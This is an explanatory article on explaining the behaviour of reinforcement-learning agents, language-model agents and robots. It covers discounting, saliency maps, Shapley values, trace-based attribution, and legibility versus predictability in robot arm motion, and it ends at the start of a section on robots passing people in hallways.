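# Can people understand what robots and reinforcement-learning agents do?

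## Why a series of decisions is harder to explain than a single prediction

Explainable sequential decision-making is a field of research on how people come to understand machines that act step by step, such as robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs. *Sequential decision-making* means making a series of linked choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. For example, a self-driving car that takes a wrong turn changes what it will meet at the next corner. In *single-shot prediction*, a system produces one output from one input, such as a label for a picture. A program that labels a thousand photographs is still making single-shot predictions, because labelling one photograph does not affect the next.

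Researchers have tried to make machines explain their decisions since the expert systems of the 1970s. A programme launched in 2017 by DARPA, the US military's research agency, shaped the modern field. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the early work focused on systems that make a single prediction, such as image classifiers, and that its methods fit those systems best. Meanwhile, researchers in automated planning, reinforcement learning and robotics worked on explaining behaviour over time, mostly without reading one another's work. Baier and the other organisers of a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany argue that all three groups face the same problem, and that parts of it don't arise when a machine makes a single prediction.

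### Agents, policies and rewards

An *agent* is a robot or program that chooses actions one after another to achieve an objective. At each step it takes in the current situation, called the *state*, and picks an action, which leads to a new situation. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy can be a short list of if-then rules or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and it can involve chance by giving each action a probability. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of the policy or, for a robot, the path that its body or hand follows.

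Many agents learn their policies by *reinforcement learning*, which is a form of trial and error. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct. Instead it receives a number at each step, the *reward*, and training shapes the policy so as to make the total over time large. The reward can stay at zero for a long stretch and arrive only at the end, as when a chess program gets a point for winning and nothing for any move before that. Most systems also shrink rewards that lie further off. A *discount factor*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total that counts is

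r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The name for this sum is the *return*. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, gives several reasons for discounting. People and animals prefer to have rewards soon, distant rewards are less certain, and money in hand can earn more money. There is a mathematical convenience too: with γ below 1, even an endless series of bounded rewards adds up to a finite number.

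Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left for a reward of 1 now or turn right for a reward of 5 two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05, which is more than 1, so the robot goes right. If the discount factor is 0.4 instead, turning right is worth only 0.4 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.8, so the robot goes left. These totals are *Q-values*. An action's Q-value is the total discounted future reward that an agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its policy. An agent that acts on its Q-values takes the action with the highest one.

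### What an observer may need to know

The *observer* is the person who watches the agent or reads an explanation of it. The observer builds a *mental model*, a picture of how the agent works that they can use to predict what it will do. Observers may want a mental model to infer the agent's goal, to predict its next action, or to judge whether they can rely on it. A model that works for one of these purposes may not work for the others.

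*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) illustrates the gap between predicting an agent's actions and knowing its goal with a small grid world in which soldiers protect farmers from skeletons. In one test, people predict which way a soldier will step next. In another, they identify the soldier's goal, such as protecting the villager, only killing skeletons, or dying as soon as possible. A step north could fit more than one of these goals, so a person might predict the step correctly and still be wrong about the goal. The reverse happens at the junction, where an observer who knows that the robot collects rewards, and how large they are, can't predict which way it will turn without knowing the discount factor.

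Researchers often ask people to predict an agent's next action because such questions are easy to write and grade. But agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, and, as *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) stresses, training rewards the whole run rather than the next move. The chance of predicting a whole sequence correctly also falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. If errors are independent, an observer who predicts each action with 90% accuracy has about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. Even with 99% accuracy, the chance of getting a hundred in a row right is only about 37%.

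Errors in predicting a series of decisions are seldom independent. An observer who is wrong about the goal will tend to make mistakes in the same kinds of places, which can make long stretches easier to predict than they would be if errors were independent. But errors compound when someone forecasts a whole route in advance, because after one wrongly predicted turn they are predicting actions for a street that the car isn't on.

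An agent can be predictable but unreliable, like a robot that drops every third cup. To rely on an agent sensibly, an observer needs to know when it fails and how badly, and a single action is often poor evidence of that. The Dagstuhl seminar report *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose 37th move in one match at first looked like a mistake. People only later recognised it as the move that led to victory. The seminar's participants concluded that even experts who know every rule of a game may not know what good play looks like.

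A recent experiment with language models also shows that seeing what follows an action can change how it is judged. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had six models judge actions that had led to success. One of them scored the actions' contribution at 0.41 on average when it saw the run only up to the action. It scored the same actions at 0.59 on average when it saw the whole run, with the label for success or failure hidden. The judges were not people, and higher scores for actions that had worked don't prove better judgement in general.

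### Tools made for single predictions

The best-known explanation tools come from single-shot prediction, and most of them do *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input by how much it moved the output. If a program sorts job adverts into IT and everything else, attribution might show that the word "software" pushed an advert towards IT and "accounting" pushed it away. One popular way to compute the scores uses the *Shapley value* from game theory. It considers every order in which the features could be added one at a time, and a feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added. For example, if two parties in a 100-seat parliament hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2, any two parties together have a majority but no party has one alone. All three parties therefore have the same Shapley value, one third.

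A *saliency map* applies the same idea to pictures. It marks the parts of the input that most affected one decision, usually with a coloured overlay. To make one, a program can blur or grey out a small patch of the picture, run the network again, and record how much the output changes. It repeats this for each patch and highlights those that changed the output most. Other versions instead use the network's equations to calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

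These tools can also be applied to agents. A policy network takes in an image and puts out an action, much as a classifier takes in an image and puts out a label, and researchers began making saliency maps of game-playing agents in the 2010s. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined the conclusions people drew from these maps. Its main example was Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets in behind it. In one frame, the saliency map highlighted such a tunnel, but this did not by itself show that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and her co-authors mirrored the wall, which moved the tunnel to the other side, the highlight did not move with it.

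The inference was wrong because "aiming" describes what an agent does over many frames, and the saliency map covered only one. Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that had used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support. They advised treating such maps as a source of guesses to test.

### Reasons that lie in the future

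A tool that works on a classifier does much worse on an agent mainly because, according to Baier and colleagues, the reason for an agent's action lies in its expected consequences. Attribution may show which features of the scene led to the action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent will deal with whatever follows.

Two robots at the same spot at the junction, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.4, can receive the same camera image and turn in opposite directions. They do so because the first counts a reward two steps away at 81% of its value and the second at 16%. No saliency map of the image can show this. The robots may run different networks, so their maps could well differ, with one highlighting the left-hand turning and the other the right. But an observer would learn from the maps only that each robot was sensitive to the turning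 it took.

Information that explains an agent's action can also have no effect on the agent's outcome. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes an agent's behaviour from its outcomes, and both from predictions of those outcomes. In its example, a driverless car navigates by road signs, losing 1 point for each leg of the trip and gaining 10 on arrival. At the first crossroads the sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign fully accounts for the turn. But the road to the left is just as short, so the car can expect 8 points with or without the sign, and the sign contributes nothing to the outcome. At the second crossroads, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The car can expect 9 points from there with the sign, but without it the car must guess and can expect only 4, the average of 9 and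 −1, so this sign contributes 5 points.

Predictions are a separate matter because a forecaster can use information that the driver ignores. The signs also show the distance to the destination, which the car may ignore but a bystander could use to estimate how long the trip will last. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier version of this work by the same three researchers, found that people were confusing decisions, performance and predictions. Shapley values computed for an agent's policy explain its decisions but not how well it performs. Those computed for its value function, which forecasts the return, explain only that forecast.

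Besides the consequences of an agent's decisions, its objective may need explaining. An image classifier's objective is clearly to produce the right label, but agents have a much wider range of objectives. Some have to reach a particular situation, some collect reward, and some have to follow a particular kind of route, such as one that visits the pharmacy before the ward and never enters the kitchen. A reward function can be a page of code with weights for speed, safety and energy use. Even at the junction, where the rewards are just 1 and 5, an observer who knew both numbers would not understand the left turn without also knowing the discount factor.

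### Applying the tools at every step

Running a single-shot tool at each decision in a trajectory does not show how the decisions fit together. For the robot that turns right, the tool would produce one map at the junction, another a step later, and a third at the reward. Each map might be accurate about its own moment, but the map at the junction still includes neither the reward of 5 nor the discount factor, and the method has no rule for combining the three maps into a reason for the first turn. Gyevnar and Towers also note that, on a long run, a developer would have to go through hundreds of explanations and might still miss the agent's larger rationale.

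The objection is much stronger if "apply" means "rebuild". Beechey, Smith and Şimşek rebuilt the Shapley method to explain outcomes, keeping the arithmetic but applying it to the agent's return instead of its choice of action. They compared the return the agent would get with and without a piece of information at one point, while its behaviour everywhere else stayed the same.

Others have adapted attribution to *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as search engines or booking systems. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a method that feeds the agent's history back to the model piece by piece, in the original order, and measures how much more likely each piece makes the final action. If a piece makes the action much more likely, the method treats it as a candidate cause and searches it for the sentences responsible.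 This is real progress in explaining what led to an action, but the method doesn't address what the agent stood to gain by it.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for methods that trace an agent's behaviour back to its causes, shows that even this backward question is hard. The causes often lay far back in the run, and for many unsafe behaviours no single component of the history gave an adequate explanation. A tool that scores the inputs to one step at a time is poorly suited to finding causes that are distant or spread across several components.

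Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compare the older tools with a trajectory-based method in *From Features to Actions*. In the half of the study on single predictions, they slightly changed the inputs in the job-advert task and checked whether attribution still ranked the words in the same order. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.86 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. So attribution on a classifier can be fairly stable, though this depends on the classifier.

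The other half concerned language-model agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 errands on the web. The researchers used the *trace*, the log of every action, tool call and reply. A language model, GPT-5, judged each trace without access to the result and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools, sticking to a coherent plan and keeping track of the current state of the task. State-tracking errors stood out on the airline tasks, where the judge found them in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Typically the early steps looked reasonable, but the agent's record of the case gradually diverged from the facts until a later tool call was bound to fail.

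The 2.7 ratio is less reliable than it looks. A model assigned the labels, not people who had checked the runs. State-tracking errors are associated with failure, but they may not cause it, since hard tasks may produce both. The percentages fit 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the paper's results table lists 22 failures and 28 successes. The pattern did not appear in the web errands, where the ratio was 0.9, but only two of those runs succeeded, so almost any ratio could have come out.

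The results from the two halves can't be compared directly either, since the stability of a word ranking and the frequency of an error are measured on different scales. The nearest thing to a direct comparison came when Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, trained a small model to predict success from them, and ran attribution on that model. This produced a sensible list of the faults that go with failure in general, with state tracking second, but unlike the trace, it could not show where a given run went wrong. They did not test attribution on the agents' individual steps, and their position on it is closer to the sceptic's than the headline result suggests. They hold that step-level attribution can be informative, provided that it comes with the alternatives the agent had, the memory and other conditions behind the choice, and some way of combining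 the local explanations into an account of the whole run.

### Long plans, changed plans and people watching

Even a perfect way to explain each action through its consequences would leave the question of how to explain a whole policy, which covers every situation the agent might meet. The number of possible situations grows very quickly. Twenty sensors that are each either on or off already allow more than a million combinations. A plan is only a list of actions, but Baier and colleagues observe that conveying one with hundreds or thousands of steps is not trivial. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy. In their seminar report, Baier and colleagues criticize many methods for either explaining isolated actions and missing the larger picture, or summarizing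 entire policies in ways that are often too general to help.

Shortening the description of an agent's behavior makes it less accurate or less complete. One common approach is to train a *decision tree*, a flowchart of simple questions, to imitate the agent's network. In one study in Saulières's survey, deeper trees performed more like the original agent, which played a Mario game, but were harder to read. Someone who gets the readable tree is therefore learning about a somewhat different agent. A *policy summary*, a small set of situations or clips chosen to show how an agent behaves in general, avoids this problem because the clips are real, but it leaves out nearly everything else the agent does.

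A robot also has to carry out its decisions, whereas a classifier is finished once it has produced its label. A delivery robot may plan a route down a corridor, find a locked door that its map doesn't show, and head for the lift instead. An explanation of the original plan could be correct and still not help the person waiting for the parcel understand why the robot stopped and changed course. They need an explanation of an event that the robot's model did not contain, and then of the robot's change of plan. Baier and colleagues list explaining both among the open questions of the field.

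People more readily attribute intentions to a machine that acts over time than to one that labels pictures. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked 54 people to watch short animated traffic scenes and explain in their own words what a blue car was doing. Half were told that it was a self-driving car, and half only that it was a car. Another 382 people then rated the explanations. People were just as likely to refer to mental states for the self-driving car as for a human driver. Explanations that seemed to be more about the car's goals or intentions got better ratings, and no other quality that the researchers measured predicted the ratings as well.

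That shows designers what people like to hear, which is not the same as what gives them a correct picture. An observer who sees the robot with a discount factor of 0.4 turn left might call it impatient, which is a rather good description of a low discount factor. But the observer would say the same of a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 that turned left because its camera had missed the right-hand turning, and would be wrong. The word fits the behaviour of both robots, but anyone who relied on it to repair the second would look for the fault in the wrong part.

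Designers can also make use of people's habit of reading purpose into movement. Because people nearby can see a robot move, its behaviour can tell them what they need to know without a chart or text. Baier and colleagues point to robots whose movements show that they can't do a task, and to *legible* motion, in which a robot arm shapes its path so that people can tell early which object it is reaching for.

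## A robot arm reaching for one of two objects

A robot helping a person clear a table reaches for the right-hand bottle of two that stand close together. If its hand takes the straightest path, the person can't tell for a while which bottle it is heading for. Swinging out to the right first makes the target clear earlier, but the movement looks a little odd. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) used tasks like this in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* to separate two properties of motion that roboticists had often treated as one.

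*Legible* motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. *Predictable* motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects to see. Predictable motion is also legible when only one goal fits the movement. But a straight path towards one of two neighbouring bottles fits both of them for much of its length, so an observer may expect that path and still be unable to tell early on which bottle the robot is reaching for. Roboticists tended to assume that predictable motion would also make the robot's goal clear.

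*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), an extended account of the work, compares the two properties to handwriting. People write neatly when somebody else has to read a note, but scrawl in their diaries. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl, so it is predictable even though it is hard to read.

### Reading goals from actions

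The distinction between legibility and predictability comes from psychology. Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, who study how infants understand actions, described two inferences, one from action to goal and the other from goal to action. Someone who sees a woman pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that she wants coffee, while someone who already knows that she wants coffee expects her to pour the beans. Legibility depends on the first inference and predictability on the second.

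Both inferences rely on people expecting an agent to pursue its goal efficiently, which psychologists call the *principle of rational action*. Infants show surprise when an action makes no sense for its apparent goal. The principle also seems to extend to machines. One study that Dragan and Srinivasa cite found that infants of six and a half months attributed goals to a humanoid robot's movements as well as to a person's.

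In 2009, the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed *inverse planning*, an account of how people understand actions that turns this principle into a calculation. A planner starts from a goal and works out an efficient way to reach it. An observer starts from the movement so far and judges how well it would serve each possible goal. If a hand moves straight toward the right-hand bottle, its movement so far is efficient for reaching that bottle and slightly wasteful for reaching the other.

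### From the cost of a path to a legibility score

To make this precise, Dragan and Srinivasa give every path a *cost*, which is lower the more efficient the path would seem to the observer. The simplest cost is the path's length. Observers wouldn't be astonished by a path slightly longer than the shortest one, so every path stays possible, but its probability falls exponentially as its cost rises:

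P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of the path)

When paths are scored by length, a path one unit longer than another to the same goal is about 37% as probable. The shortest path is the most probable, and therefore the most predictable.

Partway through a reach, the observer has seen only a piece of the path, from the start S to the hand's present position Q. The probability of seeing that piece, if the robot is heading for goal G, is the share of all paths from S to G that begin with it, counting each path by its probability. There are infinitely many such paths. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use an approximation, Laplace's method, which replaces each sum over paths with a constant times the value for the cheapest one. This gives

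P(S→Q | G) ≈ exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)])

where C(S→Q) is the cost of the piece already seen and V is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The quantity in square brackets is a detour. It is the extra cost of getting to G by way of what the observer has seen, compared with going there directly. If there is no detour the expression equals 1, and it shrinks as the detour grows.

Bayes' rule then converts these values into probabilities for the goals:

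P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) × P(G)

P(G) is how likely the observer thought each goal was before the robot moved. Dividing by the total over all the goals makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0) and the bottles stand at (1, 4) and (−1, 4), each 4.12 units away and equally likely at the outset. On the straight path to the right-hand bottle, the hand passes through (0.25, 1). It has made no detour if it is going right, and a detour of only 0.16 if it is going left. The values are exp(0) = 1 for the right-hand bottle and exp(−0.16) = 0.85 for the left. A quarter of the way along, the right-hand bottle therefore gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.85), or about 0.54, which is only slightly better than chance.

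If the hand instead goes to (1, 1) first and then straight up to the right-hand bottle, the detour at (1, 1) is 0.29 for the right-hand bottle and 0.90 for the left-hand one, which gives values of 0.75 and 0.41. The probability of the right-hand bottle is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.41), or about 0.65. This start is less efficient than the straight one for either bottle, but it is so much worse for the left-hand bottle that the observer can be more confident the hand is going to the right-hand one. The whole path is 4.41 units long, about 7% longer than the straight one.

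The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement and gives early moments more weight, because an observer benefits most from an early answer:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A common choice for the weight f(t) is T − t, the time remaining in a movement of length T. The score can be roughly calculated from just four moments. If the hand reaches heights 0, 1, 2 and 3 at equal intervals, the weights at those moments are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

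| Height of the hand | Weight | Right-hand bottle, straight path | Right-hand bottle, exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Weighted average | | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The gap between these numbers depends on how strictly the observer judges inefficiency. If every unit of length counted five times as much, the probabilities at height 1 would be 0.69 for the straight path and 0.95 for the exaggerated one.

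To generate legible motion, a computer starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly shifts its points in whatever direction raises the legibility score. Dragan and Srinivasa based their measure of a path's efficiency on squared speed instead of length, but the straight path is still the most efficient. The resulting path bends away from the wrong object, much as animators exaggerate a character's movements, although nobody programmed the method to exaggerate. The bend is larger when the objects are closer together. With three objects in a row, however, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because bending either way would point to a neighbour.

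### Testing the two kinds of path

Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people, recruited online, videos of a character reaching for one of two nearby objects. The character was a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person whose head the researchers had cropped out so that their gaze wouldn't reveal the target. Each character had two paths, one that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility. The researchers kept the timing, elbow position and finger movements the same on HERB's two paths.

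Some participants judged predictability. They knew the goal, imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched both videos for one character and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched that path. The others judged legibility by watching a single video and stopping it as soon as they thought they knew which object the character was reaching for. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero.

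The exaggerated (legible) paths averaged 6.75 on this score and the predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. So people identified the goal better from the exaggerated paths, but the type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. The advantage was clear for the dot and HERB but weaker for the human. People who saw the exaggerated human reach were usually right, but they waited longer before answering, perhaps because they have firm ideas about how a human arm should move.

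The predictable paths matched people's expectations better by 0.8 points on average, again a small effect. The difference was clear for the dot. The paper also reports it for the human, but gives a p-value of 0.28, which is not significant unless it is a misprint for 0.028. The difference did not hold for HERB. People found its supposedly legible path at least as predictable as the straight one, and their drawings were split between straight lines and curves that bent out to the right.

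To find out why, the researchers asked five more people with no technical background how they expected HERB to reach for the object. Every one of them described a different motion or gave a different reason for it:

- One expected the hand to come from the right because it was too big and would knock over the other object.
- Another also expected it to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a human.
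- A third thought that HERB would move one joint at a time, along two straight segments.
- A fourth thought that it would grasp the bottle from above.
- The fifth thought that it would push against the other object for support.

Five interviews can't show how common any of these ideas is, but they do explain how the mathematics could be right about the dot and wrong about HERB. The calculation needs the cost that the observer has in mind, and the researchers had supplied their own. People can easily judge a dot's efficiency against a straight line, but to judge an unfamiliar arm they also have to guess at its size, flexibility and caution. (The fit between a robot's behaviour and an observer's beliefs about its abilities is called *explicability*.) Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that robots could learn the cost from demonstrations by the observer, or that people could get used to the robot's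 way of moving. In their early results, familiarisation helped with straight, natural motion, but much less with motion that followed a more unusual cost.

### How much exaggeration people accept

A more basic flaw in the legibility formula is that it can give an object a high probability even when the hand's path makes little sense as a way to reach it. In the example with the bottles, suppose the hand goes to (10, 1), far to the right of both. A path to the right-hand bottle through that point would be nearly five times as long as the direct one, and most observers would conclude that the robot was broken. The formula still gives the right-hand bottle a probability of about 0.87, higher than at (1, 1).

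This happens because the cost of the movement so far is the same whichever bottle the robot is heading for, so it cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Only the comparison between the bottles remains. The formula allows for no other explanation, such as a fault or a different goal, so a program that maximises the score can keep exaggerating. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with their own cost function and two goals, the program never reaches a point where more exaggeration stops raising the score.

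Their remedy was a *trust region*, a cap on how unpredictable the path could be, and the program looked for the most legible path within it. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) introduced the method, and the 2014 article describes the tests in detail. The researchers set the cap at 0 (the fully predictable path), 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each participant watched one slow video of the dot and stopped it when they knew the goal. There were 297 usable responses.

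Legibility rose with the cap at first and was highest at 40. The choice of path accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, far more than in the first experiment, although this test used only the dot. Beyond 40, legibility didn't rise further, but it didn't drop significantly either, which surprised the researchers. The individual responses showed that with the largest cap, people mostly either answered almost at once or waited until the end. Some recognized the goal from the initial swing to the right and the rest only when the dot arrived, so the score was of little use for judging how people interpreted the motion in between.

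A follow-up with 90 people tested that stretch. They watched the first half of a path, named the goal and rated their confidence. Both accuracy and confidence were higher with the cap at 40 than at 0 or 320. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were also much more likely to think the dot was going to neither object. So exaggeration helps only up to a point, but stopping a video at the first good guess is a poor way to find that point.

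The cap of 40 is specific to one cost function, one dot and one arrangement of objects, so it can't be used to decide how far a real arm should bend its path. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still uses the 2013 distinction and gives the same general warning, that large deviations from expected motion may make a robot less predictable.

### Where the observer stands

A swing to the right is easy to see from across the table or from above. Someone sitting beside the robot may hardly notice it, because the hand moves mostly towards or away from them. The original calculation did not account for the observer's viewpoint and assumed they knew the hand's exact position at every moment.

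*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) corrected this by projecting the path and the objects onto the flat image that the observer sees and computing the costs there. From the side, the farther bottle appears higher in the image than the nearer one, so the robot best signals a reach for the farther bottle by exaggerating its path upwards.

They also dealt with objects that block the view. An observer can't see exaggerated motion while the hand is hidden, so the method puts it in the visible parts of the path. In a test with 94 usable responses, people identified the goal better when the method accounted for the hidden region.

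The change of viewpoint also helped, but in a test with a dot seen from the side, the score for both kinds of path fell near the end, as the dot came down towards its target. Several people wrote that it "appeared to be changing goals". They may have taken rising to mean "farther away", which would make the descent look like a change of goal.

People watching a simulated robot arm named the right goal 20% of the time when its path was planned without accounting for their viewpoint, and 44% of the time when the planning accounted for it. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that, from some viewpoints, changing the arm's motion may not be enough, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

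Viewpoint also matters when choosing a legibility formula. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten formulas from six papers. Researchers normally test a formula by generating the path it rates best and showing people that path beside a rival. Wallkotter and colleagues instead made a set of paths without using any of the formulas, asked people to guess the goal from part of each path, and checked which formulas ranked the paths as people did. People's guesses depended on the viewing angle and on how much of the path they had seen.

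### Straight paths and other cues

Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, describe two earlier comparisons that cast doubt on whether exaggeration is needed. In one, straight motions conveyed a robot's intent better than curved ones. In the other, simpler and straighter motions could be as expressive as the legible kind, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

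Kebüde and colleagues also looked at what people do. They asked 14 participants to reach for one of two bottles, first with nobody watching and then for an observer to whom they should make their target clear, or in the opposite order. When trying to communicate, people moved more slowly, taking 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650, and opened their hand to its widest earlier in the reach. Many changed their grip, for example by taking the bottle from the top. They hardly exaggerated their path, except in some cases where one bottle partly blocked the other. (In the pilot, two people who already knew about the research on legible robots did exaggerate, a good deal.)

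The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm and showed 30 people 96 videos each. The score was the fraction of the video a person needed to see before guessing correctly, so lower was better. A wrong guess counted as the whole video. The average score was 0.53 with no cues and worse, at 0.63, with exaggeration alone. It was 0.46 with a changed grip and slower motion, and 0.44 with all four cues.

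This doesn't refute the legibility formula, because the exaggerated paths didn't come from it. The researchers modelled them on one participant's movements and showed them from a single viewpoint, on a screen with little sense of depth. Earlier work on viewpoints had shown that a sideways bend can fail under such conditions. But the study does show that exaggeration can't be assumed to help, and that people use other cues besides the shape of the path.

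More objects make the problem harder. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, had 40 people watch real Baxter robots reach for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 objects crowded together. They compared their own method, which steers the hand around the other objects, with one that keeps the hand high until it is above the target. The two methods did about equally well with the row of five. Both did significantly worse in the crowded scene, though the new method's performance dropped less. An experiment with two bottles is therefore weak evidence about a cluttered kitchen counter. Asked for suggestions, many participants wanted smoother motion without sharp turns, and many of those recommended straight lines.

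### Motion from learned models

Recent systems often learn legible motion from examples instead of calculating each path from a formula. Many use a *diffusion model*, a neural network trained to remove noise from examples. To produce a movement, the model starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step until they form a path like those in its training data. Extra inputs can steer it towards a particular style of path.

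*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with an adjustable legibility setting, from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). One diffusion model draws a path at the chosen level, and another turns the path into robot actions. At the highest setting, the system did about as well as the earlier Legibility Diffuser, which can only aim for maximum legibility, on two computed legibility scores.

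Someone still has to choose the setting that determines how legible the robot should be. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice. Its program draws an ellipse around the area between the robot and its target. If another object falls inside the ellipse, the program treats the scene as ambiguous and steers the diffusion model towards legible paths. Otherwise, it steers the model towards efficient ones. Additional networks do the steering. They were trained on the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of 200 simulated demonstrations, while the original model stayed unchanged.

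In a reaching task, this system scored 0.58 on a combined measure of legibility and efficiency in ambiguous scenes, slightly below Legibility Diffuser's 0.61. In clear scenes, it scored 0.74, compared with only 0.43 for Legibility Diffuser. That gain makes sense, since bending the path in a clear scene takes extra time and gives the observer no new information. The system also ran on a real robot arm.

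Both studies relied on computed scores and left testing the motion on people to future work. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues list three earlier learning-based methods whose creators did not go beyond computed scores either. One score that both studies use adds up the hand's distance from the wrong object, with more weight on the early part of the path. A hand that wandered off to (10, 1) would therefore score very well, although the trust-region experiments suggest that people would stop believing it was going to either bottle. Models that imitate sensible demonstrations are unlikely to go that far, but if they did, the problem would not show up in the score.

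*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from people for motion calculated from a formula. It studied robot arms that a person with a motor impairment might steer with a joystick while the robot helps. The robot has to guess which object the person wants, and the person needs to know what it has guessed. At each step, the program chooses a movement that makes progress and fits the guessed object much better than the most similar alternative.

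In a simulation with 20 people and two nearby targets, the program paused halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. People answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with a medium weight on legibility and 99% with a high weight. The two legible versions did not differ significantly, and some people found the stronger one too assertive. Another 15 people used a real arm, and with legible assistance they put 27% less effort into steering, although the task took 12% longer. They did not answer questions about the robot's guess during the movement, so the 96% and 99% apply only to the simulation. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should make such a mistake easier to notice, but they point out that a forceful robot could make the mistake harder to override.

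All of this assumes that the robot has to communicate through motion. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared motion with speech and text. They showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. People were right about 14% of the time without any signal, 44% when the robot leaned or gestured, 82% when it spoke and 88% when it displayed text. The body movements did not come from a legibility formula, and online videos may overstate how well speech and text work, since speech is harder to hear on a noisy street and text is harder to read from behind the robot. Still, bending the robot's path needs a stronger justification where a screen or loudspeaker would work. Motion does not require a shared language or extra equipment, but it has to suit people who are themselves moving. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction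 Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares two signals a robot can give people in a hallway, its destination and the side on which it will pass.

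## A robot meeting people in a hallway

Someone walking towards a robot in a narrow hallway has to step aside within a few seconds, whereas someone watching a robot arm from across a table can wait to see which bottle it takes. The robot's best path also depends on which way the person steps. Two people usually work out how to pass each other through small shifts of path, posture and gaze. When that fails, both step to the same side and then both step back, which Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) call the "hallway dance" in *Unclogging Our Arteries*. Two of these researchers walked straight at people in a busy university building, sometimes looking towards the side they were not going to take. Of these encounters, 49% ended in a bump, a brush or a hasty sidestep when the researchers looked the wrong way, compared with 30% when they looked where they were going.

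A pedestrian who knows that a robot is going to the far end of a hallway may still not know whether to keep left or right. *Social Momentum* (Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper, 2018) therefore proposed that a robot among pedestrians should make clear how it will avoid them, rather than where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, by Pranav Goyal, Andrew Stratton and Christoforos Mavrogiannis, tested this idea on 90 people who walked past a real robot.

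### Five ways to steer

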